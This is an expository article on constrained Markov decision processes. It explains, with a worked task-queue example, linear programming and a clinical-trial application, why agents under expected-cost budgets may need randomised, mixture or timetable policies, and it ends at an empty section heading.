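# Randomised policies for AI agents under limits on expected cost or risk

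## The agent, its budget and its policy

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, earning reward while keeping another quantity, its cost, under a limit. Engineers have used the model for decades to run communication networks and manage stock, and it also fits an AI agent that should get work done without causing too much damage. The limit usually applies to the expected cost, which is the average over all possible outcomes. Under such a limit, the agent may do best by leaving some of its choices to chance, which an agent without a limit never needs to do.

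Suppose an agent works through an endless queue of identical tasks. It can do each task carefully, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, or fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The reward might represent the value of the finished work, and the cost might represent the minutes a person then spends fixing mistakes. The agent's owner sets a budget that limits the expected cost to at most 1 per task.

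### States, actions and policies

Without the cost and the budget, this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The agent sees a *state*, picks an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a next state at random. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) writes P(s, a, s′) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent reached s, so the state has to include anything in the agent's past that still matters. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. The queue has a single state, "a task is waiting", and every action returns the agent to it. With more states, an action can affect the next state as well as the immediate reward.

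A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The most general kind uses every state and action so far to assign a probability to each action available now. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A *Markov* policy may also depend on the time step. Any of these policies can be *deterministic*, meaning it always picks the same action in the same situation, or *randomised*, meaning it draws the action by chance. "Always work carefully" is stationary and deterministic. "Work fast on every fifth task" is also deterministic, but the agent has to count tasks. "Roll a die before each task and work fast on a six" is randomised and needs no counting.

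Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the field has no standard terms for policies. Some authors, including Kallenberg (2013) in *Derman's book as inspiration*, use "deterministic" only for policies that are also stationary. A theorem about deterministic policies in that narrow sense does not cover the agent that works fast on every fifth task, which matters when asking whether an agent has to randomise.

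A stationary deterministic policy is the easiest kind to run and to defend, so there should be a good reason for giving it up. A policy with memory may have to store everything that has happened. Randomising, as Grand-Clément remarks, leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the people it affects, for instance in a hospital where the actions are treatments.

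### Adding up reward and cost

An agent that runs forever collects an endless stream of rewards, and comparing policies requires a single number. One common choice is the expected *discounted total*,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all the ways the run could go, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, always working fast earns 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 and always working carefully earns 60. Costs add up in the same way, to 40 and 0, and a budget of 1 per task becomes a budget of 10 for the total. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, multiplies discounted totals by 1 − γ, which puts them back on the scale of a single step.

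Discounting gives late harm little weight. At γ = 0.9, a cost that falls fifty steps from now counts for about half a per cent of its size. That may be reasonable for money, but it is less so for damage. A designer who wants late harm to count as much as early harm can instead use the *long-run average*, which is the limit of the expected total over the first T steps, divided by T, as T grows without end. This average has the opposite fault, because costs in any fixed opening stretch do not affect it.

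The definition of long-run average cost also has to cover cases where the running average never settles. For example, an agent could do one task fast, the next two carefully, the next four fast, and so on, doubling the stretch each time. Its average cost per task would then keep swinging between about 1.33 and 2.67. Kallenberg defines the long-run cost as the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning (the limit inferior), and Saldi as the highest (the limit superior). This agent would therefore meet a budget of 2 under Kallenberg's definition but exceed it under Saldi's. The higher figure is safer for a limit meant to prevent harm. The two definitions agree for stationary policies in a finite MDP, because the running averages of such policies always converge.

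### Why an agent without a budget never needs to randomise

Suppose for now that only reward counts. In the queue, an agent that works fast with probability p earns 6 + 4p per task on average. This rises with p, so the best choice is p = 1, which means always working fast. Nor does an agent need to randomise to maximise reward in any other finite MDP. The value of an action in a state is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. An agent that randomises gets a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so it may as well take the action of highest value every time.

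The argument looks circular, because the value of an action today depends on what the agent will do tomorrow. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, deals with this by fixing the values of all states at once:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution. If we take two different guesses for v and replace each with the right-hand side computed from it, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times what it was. Repeating this step makes every guess converge to the solution. A policy that takes a maximising action in each state earns v(s) from every starting state s.

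Memory does not help either. If an agent follows a rule based on its whole history for one step and is then credited with v of the state it reaches, its expected value is again a weighted average of the bracketed quantities, so it is at most v(s). Grand-Clément repeats the comparison over more and more steps, and discounting shrinks the leftover term towards zero. The best stationary deterministic policy is therefore as good as any policy. A randomised stationary policy can match it from every starting state, but only if all the actions it uses in a state tie for the highest value.

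One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much value an agent loses by tossing a coin to choose between two actions when one is better. From a start state, the agent moves to either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0, and then returns to the start. One action reaches the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the better action has a value of about 3.32, and always choosing the worse one about 1.42. Tossing a fair coin each time has a value of 2.37, halfway between them. The coin toss loses no value only when p = 0.5, because the two actions are then equally good.

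Kallenberg notes that a finite MDP also has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for the long-run average, although the proof is different. Feinberg and Shwartz point to models with infinitely many states, or with a continuous range of actions, in which no stationary policy attains the best long-run average. Even in a finite MDP, the discounted and average criteria can favour different policies. At γ = 0.5, a single reward of 10 now is worth more than a reward of 1 at every step, which has a discounted total of 2, but the steady reward has the higher long-run average.

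### What the budget changes

A *constrained* MDP has one or more costs besides the reward, each with its own limit. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) state the problem as maximising one expected discounted total, J₀(π), over all policies π, while keeping each of several others, J₁(π) to Jₘ(π), at or above a given number. They write the limits as floors, but reversing the sign of a cost turns a ceiling on it into a floor. A policy is *feasible* if it meets every limit, and *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible policy has a higher J₀.

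In the queue, always working fast has a cost of 4 per task, which exceeds the budget. Always working carefully is feasible, but it leaves the whole budget unused and gives up 4 units of reward on every task. The best policy uses both ways of working.

Choosing the highest-value action in each state separately no longer works. Whether the agent can work fast in one state and stay within its budget depends on the cost it would incur in all the others, including states it might have reached but did not. Feinberg and Shwartz note that dynamic programming, which solves such problems one state at a time, applies directly only when there is a single suitable objective. Feinberg and colleagues add that deterministic policies are in general not enough to solve the constrained problem.

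Without constraints, one policy is best from every state. Kallenberg observes that with constraints there is generally no such policy, so the modeller has to fix the probability of each starting state in advance. The policy is then optimal and within budget for that starting distribution, and an operator who deploys the agent on a different mix of starting states has to check both properties again.

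Constrained problems of this kind grew out of work on maintenance. In 1962 Cyrus Derman showed in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* that linear programming can find the best rules for several problems of controlling a random system. A year later, in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, he looked for the longest expected time between replacements of a machine that kept the probabilities of certain bad outcomes under set bounds. In Peter Kolesar's *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* (1967), the best rule for ageing equipment under a bound on failures in service has a random element. Kallenberg treats a chapter of Derman's 1970 book as the start of the field. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the field a unified treatment, with delay, loss and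 throughput as typical competing aims. Feinberg and colleagues list queueing networks, inventory, investment and insurance among the uses, and *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies the model to medical trials that adapt as results come in.

### Two kinds of average

A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average, and people easily confuse two such averages. One is the average over many runs at one moment, which we can approximate by averaging the cost of the hundredth task across a thousand copies of the queue agent. The other is the average over time within one run, which is one copy's total cost over a very long time divided by the number of tasks it has done. A company that answers for the whole fleet may care mostly about the average over runs, but a customer who has bought one copy gets the average over time.

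The average over copies can be low while a single copy's average over time is high, and vice versa. If 200 of the thousand copies always work fast and 800 always work carefully, the average over copies is always 0.8, within the budget of 1, but each fast copy costs its owner 4 per task, four times the budget, for as long as it runs. If instead every copy works fast on every fifth task, all at the same moment, each copy's average over time is 0.8, but the average over copies is 4 at those moments. If the cost were load on a shared service, the service could fail on every fifth task even though each agent stayed within its budget over time.

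The formula for the long-run average does not remove the problem, because it divides an expected total by time, and that total is already an average over runs. If a buyer's copy is fast with probability 0.2 and careful with probability 0.8, its long-run expected cost is 0.8 per task, but no copy in the fleet actually costs 0.8 per task.

This also happens outside contrived fleets. Kallenberg works through a problem with three states in which the aim is to spend as much time as possible in state 2, while the expected share of time there must not exceed one half. An agent in state 2 never leaves it. An agent in state 3 can stay there or move to state 2, and an agent in state 1 must move to state 2 or state 3. Runs start in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. Kallenberg's optimal policy sends every run that starts in state 1 to state 2. A run that starts in state 3 moves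 to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step, and otherwise stays in state 3 permanently. The chance of ending in state 2 is then 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/2, so the policy meets its limit exactly. But half the runs end up in state 2 permanently and the other half never enter it. If state 2 were dangerous, half of all deployments would end up in permanent danger even though the policy satisfied the constraint.

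A process is *ergodic* when its average over time in one run equals its average over many runs. Whether an agent's behaviour is ergodic depends largely on whether different runs can get stuck in different places, as they do in Kallenberg's example. A designer can also limit the time average of each run directly, which is called a sample-path constraint. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) compares the two kinds of limit and finds that when runs can end in separate sets of states, a limit on expected frequencies may leave only one optimal policy, and that policy can violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The sample-path constraint does not have this defect.

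## Computing and running the best policy under an expected-cost limit

The best policy for the queue is to work fast on some tasks and carefully on others, but we still have to find the proportions. We can do that by hand for a single state, but we need a general method when there are thousands of states and each action also changes which states come next. The standard method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same quantities.

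The problem does not have that form if the unknowns are the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. The chance of being in some state at the tenth step depends on products of these probabilities from the previous nine steps. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of search-and-rescue vehicles that must not enter certain areas too often. They point out that these products make the limit non-convex, so a policy halfway between two permitted ones may be forbidden. Using different unknowns removes the products.

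### The linear programme over occupancy measures

The new unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, which together form the policy's *occupancy measure*. For discounted problems, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines the share x(s, a) as the expected discounted time the agent spends in state s taking action a, multiplied by 1 − γ. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

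The expected reward per step is then the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with the cost c(s, a) in place of the reward. If p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and d is the budget per step, the linear programme is:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s, a), for every state s′,

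Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a.

The first line of conditions contains the flow equations, one for each state. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in s′. The right side covers the two ways of getting there, starting in s′ or arriving from another step. Each additional cost adds one more limit of the same form as the one on c(s, a).

A solution gives the shares, and we turn them into a policy by division. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

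π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. If the agent spends no time in s, the formula has a zero at the bottom, and any action will do because the agent never gets there.

This recipe works because the new policy divides its time in the shares x(s, a). If y(s) is the total share of state s, replacing x(s, a) with y(s) π(a | s) in the flow equations gives one linear equation per state for the unknown y. Since γ is less than 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and the policy's true shares satisfy them.

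A policy with memory cannot do better than the best policy the programme finds. Feinberg and colleagues show this using a 1988 result by Borkar. For any policy, however much of its history it uses, some stationary randomised policy has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and costs. In each state, the stationary policy picks each action as often as the original policy does there on discounted average. Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, prove that the programme and the division rule also work when time is continuous and the rewards and costs have no upper or lower bound.

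For a limit on the long-run average cost, we set γ to 1 in the flow equations, which removes the starting probabilities, and add the condition that all shares sum to 1. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives this version for unichain problems, in which every policy leads to one set of recurring states. Without that assumption, the equations can allow shares that no policy can produce. In Kallenberg's three-state example, spending no time in state 2 satisfies them, although 3/16 of runs start in state 2 and can never leave. Multichain problems, in which runs can end in separate sets of states, therefore need further unknowns that track how runs get from their starting states to their final sets.

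Totals without discounting need even more care. Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, note that the time an agent spends in a state may be infinite and that the flow equations may have solutions that no policy produces. For example, suppose a state leads only to itself and no run reaches it. Its flow equation becomes x = x, which any number satisfies, so a solver could count unlimited reward from a state the agent never visits. With discounting, the equation becomes x = γx, and the only solution is zero.

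The queue has one state, so its single flow equation makes the two shares add up to 1. The programme is to maximise 10x(fast) + 6x(careful) subject to x(fast) + x(careful) = 1 and 4x(fast) ≤ 1. Replacing x(careful) with 1 − x(fast) turns the reward into 6 + 4x(fast), so the agent should work fast as often as the budget allows. That is a quarter of tasks, for a reward of 7 per task. The best stationary deterministic policy always works carefully and earns 6.

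### How little the agent has to randomise

An optimal policy needs very little randomisation, and we can see why by counting equations.

If a linear programme of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the region its conditions allow. Such a corner, called a *basic* solution, has at most as many non-zero unknowns as the programme has equations. There is one flow equation per state, and each cost limit becomes an equation once we add an unknown for the unused budget. So with K cost limits, the number of non-zero shares is at most the number of states plus K.

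Each state the agent visits has at least one non-zero share, because the agent has to do something there. That leaves at most K non-zero shares, each of which is an extra action in some state. States the agent never visits do not raise this number, because their flow equations reduce to 0 = 0. So one cost limit requires at most one extra action in the whole problem, even with a million states. With three limits, the agent may have to randomise between two actions in each of three states, or among four actions in one state.

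If the agent leaves part of a budget unused, that limit does not count towards K, because the unused part is then one of the non-zero unknowns. So only budgets that the agent uses in full can make it randomise.

Guo and Song give the bound in this form, following Altman's book. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages in finite unichain problems, and concludes that randomising in more than K states is never necessary. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the discounted version to countably infinite sets of states and to continuous ranges of actions.

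The bound guarantees that at least one optimal policy uses little randomisation, but it does not apply to every optimal policy. When several solutions tie, some solvers return a point between the corners, and the resulting policy may randomise in many states without performing any better. The simplex method always ends at a corner, so a designer who wants as little randomisation as possible can use it or ask another solver for a basic solution.

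We can also express the bound in terms of whole policies. The possible occupancy measures of a finite discounted problem form a solid with flat faces, and Guo and Song prove that its corners are the occupancy measures of the stationary deterministic policies. When a cost limit cuts through this solid, each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so it is a weighted average of two deterministic policies. With K limits, a weighted average of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough. Guo and Zhang show the same for long-run averages in continuous time.

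Checking whether the limits are independent before counting them can show that fewer deterministic policies are needed. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, study K sensors that share one radio channel and report to a remote controller. In each time slot, a scheduler picks one sensor and one thing for it to report on, or leaves the channel idle. Each sensor has a limit on how often it may transmit, and an overall limit brings the total to K + 1 limits, which would ordinarily require up to K + 2 deterministic schedules. But only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the overall frequency is the sum of the individual ones, and K + 1 schedules suffice.

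Sun and Pappas's problem also shows why a list of policies may not be enough to describe the mix. Some deterministic schedules never report on one of the sources, so the controller's estimate of that source stays at whatever value it had. The same schedule can then settle into different long-run patterns with different costs, so Sun and Pappas count each pair of a schedule and a pattern separately. In examples small enough to solve exactly with the linear programme, they found a budget at which the scheduler had to randomise.

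### Two types of task

Now suppose the queue contains two types of task, A and B, which are equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. Type A is the task we have used so far. On type B, working fast earns 9 and costs 1, and working carefully earns 6 and costs 0. The budget is still 1 per task on average.

The flow equations give each type half of the time:

x(A, fast) + x(A, careful) = 1/2 and x(B, fast) + x(B, careful) = 1/2.

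Each type makes up half of the tasks, so each careful share is 1/2 minus the matching fast share. After this substitution, the reward is 6 + 4x(A, fast) + 3x(B, fast), and the cost limit is 4x(A, fast) + x(B, fast) ≤ 1. Working fast adds 3 units of reward per unit of cost on type B but only 1 on type A, so the agent should work fast on B tasks first. Doing so on every B task makes x(B, fast) = 1/2 and uses half of the allowed cost. The other half allows x(A, fast) = 1/8, which means working fast on a quarter of the A tasks. The reward is then 6 + 4/8 + 3/2 = 8 per task.

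Three of the four shares are non-zero, which is the number of states plus the number of limits, and the agent randomises only on type A. The best stationary deterministic policy works fast on B and carefully on A, and earns 7.5. It matters where the agent randomises, because an agent that worked fast with the same probability on both types could do so on only 40% of tasks and would earn 7.4, less than the deterministic policy.

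Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, reach the same answer by subtracting a multiplier λ times the cost from the reward and solving the resulting problem without the limit. As λ rises, the cost of the best policy falls or stays the same, so they look for the value of λ at which the cost crosses the limit. At that value, either a single deterministic policy is optimal under the limit, or the agent can combine two deterministic policies, one on each side of the limit, by tossing a biased coin at every step to choose between them. Their proof assumes that there is one state that the agent can reach from every state under every deterministic policy.

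In the two-type queue, the penalty per unit of cost is 1. After the penalty, working fast on A is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as working carefully, and working fast on B is worth 8, compared with 6 for working carefully. The two policies to mix are "fast on everything", which costs 2.5 per task, and "fast on B only", which costs 0.5. Following "fast on everything" a quarter of the time and "fast on B only" the rest of the time brings the average cost per task to exactly 1.

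Replacing the limit with a penalty of one unit of reward per unit of cost doesn't ensure that the agent stays within the limit. Under that penalty, "fast on everything" is as good as any other policy, and the agent may well adopt it even though its expected cost is two and a half times the limit. The limit is what determines the right proportions for randomising. This causes trouble for learning algorithms that work by adjusting a penalty, and some of them return a mixture of policies instead of a single one.

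The price does help in judging whether the budget makes sense, because it is also the rate at which reward rises with the budget. In this queue, reward rises by 3 units per unit of budget until the budget reaches 0.5, then by 1 unit until it reaches 2.5, and not at all after that. If the owner thinks a minute of a person's repair work is worth 2 units of reward, a budget of 1 is too generous, because raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.5 units of reward and uses half a minute of repair work, which is worth 1 unit. At a budget of 0.5, the agent would also not need to randomise.

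### Three ways to run the same mix

In the linear programme's solution, the agent of the original queue works fast a quarter of the time, which it can do in many ways. Suppose one deployment handles 1,000 tasks. The agent could make a fresh draw before each task and work fast with probability 1/4. It could make one draw at the start, then work fast on all 1,000 tasks with probability 1/4 and carefully on all of them otherwise. Or it could follow a timetable and work fast on every fourth task. All three methods have an expected cost of 1 per task, but individual runs look very different.

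| Way of running the mix | Expected cost per task | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that average twice the budget or more | What the agent has to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each task | 1 | 0.055 | practically none | nothing |
| One draw at the start | 1 | 1.73 | 25% | the result of the draw |
| Timetable | 1 | 0 | none | a counter |

With fresh draws, the number of fast tasks is usually within about 27 of the expected 250. The standard deviation of the average cost is 4 × √(¼ × ¾ / 1000), or about 0.055. Nearly half of the runs go over the budget, but only about 3% average more than 1.1. The average cost varies less in longer runs.

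A *mixture policy* draws one of several policies at the start of a run and keeps to it. Here, a quarter of runs average 4 and the rest average 0, and making the runs longer does not change that. This is equivalent to the earlier fleet in which some copies always work fast and the rest always work carefully, and anyone who buys a single copy faces the same risk.

A mixture policy stays closer to the budget if the agent repeats the draw at regular intervals. Repeating it after every 100 tasks reduces the standard deviation over 1,000 tasks from 1.73 to 0.55, and repeating it after every ten tasks reduces it to 0.17. This is less straightforward when actions affect later states, because after each switch the agent needs time to settle into the new policy's usual pattern, and its costs in the meantime may differ from those of either policy.

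In the literature, "mixed" can mean either kind of draw. Beutler and Ross use "mixed policy" for a fresh coin toss at every step, which is nearly the opposite of a mixture policy in the sense used here. Describing a system as running a mix of a bold and a cautious policy is therefore ambiguous unless the description also states when the draw takes place.

Drawing once at the start and drawing afresh at each visit may also require different probabilities. Suppose two policies differ only in what they do in state A. The bold one spends 80% of its time there and the cautious one 20%. If the agent picks one of them at the start with a fair coin, it spends 50% of its time in A on average, with 40 percentage points from bold runs and 10 from cautious ones. By the division rule, a stationary policy with the same expected cost must act boldly in A with probability 40/50, or 0.8. Tossing the fair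 coin at each visit would give a different policy with a different cost. This difference does not arise in the queue, because the agent's actions there do not affect what comes next.

The timetable needs no randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a round-robin policy of this general kind is optimal for long-run averages in unichain problems with a single limit. It conjectures the same for a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole past but needs hardly any more storage than a deterministic policy. In the queue, an agent could steer by keeping a running total of its cost and working fast only when doing so would not push its average above 1. It would then work fast on tasks 4, 8, 12 and so on, as in the timetable.

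Altman and Shwartz (1991) show in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that, under some regularity conditions, long-run average costs depend only on how often the agent uses each action in each state along a run. A policy that uses a counter to produce the right frequencies can therefore match a randomised one. *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* develops this idea into policies that alternate between several deterministic policies. For average costs, an optimal policy of this type exists and is easy to compute. It also suits an agent that is still learning about its surroundings, because the agent can change how often it uses each deterministic policy as it learns.

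An agent that follows a timetable must keep its counter through restarts. If it works fast on the first task of every four and restarts often without keeping the counter, it will exceed its cost limit. People who know the timetable can send in their most delicate tasks when the agent is due to work carefully, leaving others with worse service. If all the agents in a fleet start their counters together, they also incur their costs together. Fresh random draws avoid this last problem only if the copies draw independently, which they don't if they start from the same random seed.

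Averages over a whole run can also hide bad stretches. With fresh draws, about 1.4% of all blocks of 20 tasks contain ten or more fast ones, giving an average cost of at least twice the budget. The timetable has exactly five in every block. *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints* (2024) measures this instability by how far the average strays inside a fixed-length window that slides along the run. Optimising several long-run averages while keeping every window stable is computationally hard, but the paper offers the first method for MDPs that works at a practical scale. The limit should apply to each afternoon if the person who fixes the agent's mistakes can handle only so many in that time.

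Discounting makes the choice of timetable matter even more. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the expected discounted total is 10. Fresh draws and the single draw at the start both meet it exactly. Working fast on tasks 4, 8, 12 and so on gives a total of 8.5, because the costs come late, but working fast on tasks 1, 5, 9 and so on gives 11.6, which breaks the limit.

An agent with a discounted budget can also stop randomising after a while. A stationary randomised policy may keep randomising forever, but *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that another optimal policy randomises only during an initial period, with at most as many extra actions as there are limits. In the queue, the agent could work fast on the first two tasks, work fast on the third with probability 0.74, and work carefully from then on. Its expected discounted cost would be 10 and its expected discounted reward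 70, the same as if it randomised afresh for each task.

But another policy has exactly the same totals. The agent works carefully on the first 13 tasks and works fast on the 14th with probability 0.84. From the 15th task on, it always works fast and costs its owner 4 per task, four times the intended rate. The discounted programme cannot distinguish these two policies, because both have the same occupancy measure. A designer who would accept only one of them needs a different limit, or has to specify how the agent runs the mix.

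### A clinical trial with two limits

*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* uses the bound on randomisation in its design for a trial comparing two treatments. Patients arrive one at a time, and each patient's result, success or failure, is known before the next is treated. The state records the successes and failures so far on each treatment, and the aim is to have as many successes as possible during the trial. Two limits require a low chance of declaring a difference between equally good treatments and a high chance of detecting a real difference.

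Each limit is based on its own assumption about how well the treatments work, so its expected cost is averaged over a different set of possibilities from the reward. The paper reweights the costs so that one linear programme can cover the reward and all the limits. By the bound, some optimal design needs at most two actions beyond one per state. In a trial with 75 patients, that design has to choose a treatment in about 1.4 million states, and it needs to randomise in at most two of them.

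The paper correctly remarks that the limits naturally produce randomisation, which trial designers usually want. But randomising in two states out of 1.4 million is far too little for the usual purposes of randomisation in medicine, such as keeping doctors from guessing which treatment comes next. The main results instead use policies that give every patient at least a 5% chance of receiving each treatment, and the bound then applies only to the extra mixing between a 95/5 lottery and a 5/95 one.

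With 75 patients, the design has 46.9 expected successes, against 45.3 for an earlier method that adds a penalty when too few patients receive one of the treatments. With 200 patients, the figures are 128 and 122. Part of the gain may come from the new design's looser rules, because the earlier method gives each patient at least a 10% chance of either treatment. The new design also estimates the difference between the treatments less accurately. All these figures were calculated from the designs, without a trial on patients. The journal version, published online in 2025, again reports substantially better expected outcomes when the only limits are on false positives and on the power to detect a difference.

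Solving the full linear programme at this size takes a lot of computation. The paper instead searches for the right penalty weights, working backwards from the last patient for each weight it tries. This takes about 7 seconds on a laptop for 75 patients and 5 minutes for 200. For the 75-patient trial, the result is within about 0.013% of the best possible value.

The limit on false positives applies to an average over all the success rates that two equally good treatments might share, so the false-positive rate can exceed the limit at some of those success rates. To allow for this, the paper limits the average to 5% with 75 patients and 7% with 200 for a test with a nominal error rate of 10%.

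## Deciding whether the agent needs to randomise

The queue agent earns 7 per task if it works fast on a random quarter of its tasks, but only 6 if it always works carefully. This contradicts a standard argument in decision theory that tossing a coin never improves a decision. The reason the argument fails here also shows which agents need to randomise.

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) considers a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. Stopping wastes time and petrol, but driving through risks a fine if a police officer is watching. The expected utility of tossing a coin is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the two options, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. For the same reason, an agent without a budget gains nothing by randomising. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) concludes that someone who maximises expected utility will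 toss a coin only when indifferent between the options.

Icard also points out that randomising is useful only if some mix of options is worth more than the weighted average of its parts. A budget makes this possible. Suppose we assign a value of minus infinity to any policy that exceeds the budget. Then always working fast is worth minus infinity, always working carefully is worth 6, and the mix is worth 7, which is more than any weighted average of the two. In the standard argument, a single expected quantity measures how good a policy is, but the queue agent has to track two. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) likewise states that deterministic policies do as well as randomised ones when there is one objective, but that with several objectives, randomising can reach combinations of outcomes that no deterministic policy reaches.

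The coin has no advantage if we subtract the agent's costs from its reward at the multiplier, which is 1 here as in the two-type queue. Fast work, careful work and any mix of them are then all worth 6, so the agent is indifferent between them, as Zollman requires. The coin earns an extra unit of reward because the budget lets the agent incur one unit of cost per task without a deduction, and an agent that always works carefully doesn't use that allowance.

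The same indifference holds at the optimum of any finite problem with an expected-cost limit. With the right multiplier, an optimal policy also maximises expected reward minus the multiplier times expected cost. A mix can reach that maximum only if every course of action in it has that same value.

We can also use the multiplier to measure how much reward randomising adds. Suppose we subtract λ from the agent's reward for each unit of expected cost above the budget and add λ for each unit below it. This adjustment never lowers the reward of a policy within the budget, so that policy's original reward cannot exceed the highest adjusted reward of any policy. With λ = 1, working fast gives 10 − 3 = 7 and working carefully gives 6 + 1 = 7, so 7 is an upper bound, and no other λ gives a lower one. The randomised policy reaches 7, while the best stationary deterministic policy reaches only 6. This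 difference of 1 is the *duality gap* for deterministic policies. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), which plans when roadside radio units should switch off to save energy, cites a proof by Paternain and colleagues that randomised policies have no such gap, so any remaining gap is the reward lost by ruling out randomisation.

Zollman raises a further difficulty for anyone who strictly prefers a coin toss to one of its outcomes. After the coin comes up "careful", the queue agent can expect only 6 from the task, so it would rather toss again. If it may keep tossing until "fast" comes up, it works fast on every task and costs its owner 4 each time. The result of each toss therefore has to be binding, and the owner could use a log of the tosses to check that the agent followed it.

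Icard does accept one strong reason for randomising, which is limited memory. In the queue, an agent with a counter can follow a timetable instead, but one without a counter needs to randomise. An agent with only one task also needs to randomise, because it has no other tasks over which to spread the cost.

### When one outcome of the coin can pay for another

Randomising can help only if the limit allows a lower cost or risk under one random outcome to offset a higher one under another. Suppose the agent makes all its coin tosses before the run and records the results. It then follows a deterministic policy, which may depend on the time step and on what has happened so far. A randomised policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic policies, which we can call branches. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) also describes this decomposition for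 agents that have to reach a goal.

The expected reward of the randomised policy is the average over its branches, so at least one branch earns that much or more. If this branch obeys the limit, the agent can follow it every time without randomising. The best branch always obeys a limit that applies to every branch separately, but it may exceed one that applies only to the average, with other branches using less of the budget to compensate. In the queue, each fast task uses 3 more than its share of the budget, and three careful tasks offset the excess.

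McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for agents whose accumulated cost must never exceed the budget at any point in any run. They convert any randomised policy that meets this limit into a deterministic one by choosing, after each possible history, the highest-value action among those the randomised policy might take. The new policy takes only actions that the old one might have taken, so it cannot break the limit, and its expected reward is at least as high.

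Suppose the queue agent has 1,000 tasks and its total cost must not exceed 1,000 in any run. Choosing at random for each task would often break this limit, but the agent can work fast on exactly 250 tasks and earn an average of 7 per task in every run. The owner can therefore replace the limit on expected cost with this much stricter one without losing any reward. If the cost of each task had to stay at or below 1, the agent could never work fast and would earn 6 per task.

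The deterministic policy usually has to track its accumulated cost. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 takes two steps, and the first randomly costs 0 or 1. At the second step, it can take an action that earns 100 and costs 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take this action whenever the first step cost 0, but one that forgets must never take it. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

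A limit on the probability of a large cost also lets good runs offset bad ones, up to a permitted share of bad runs. McMahan and Zhu therefore group such limits with expected-cost limits, as constraints that typically call for randomised policies.

Even when low-cost outcomes can offset high-cost ones, the agent may not need to randomise. With a budget of 4 or more, the original queue agent works fast all the time. Randomising also doesn't help if the agent has a good enough middle option. If it could work at a medium pace, with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 1, it would get a higher reward than the mix, and its cost would be the same on every task. A designer who finds an agent randomising between two extremes could first check whether the list of actions leaves out a sensible option in between.

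### Noise that does the work of a coin

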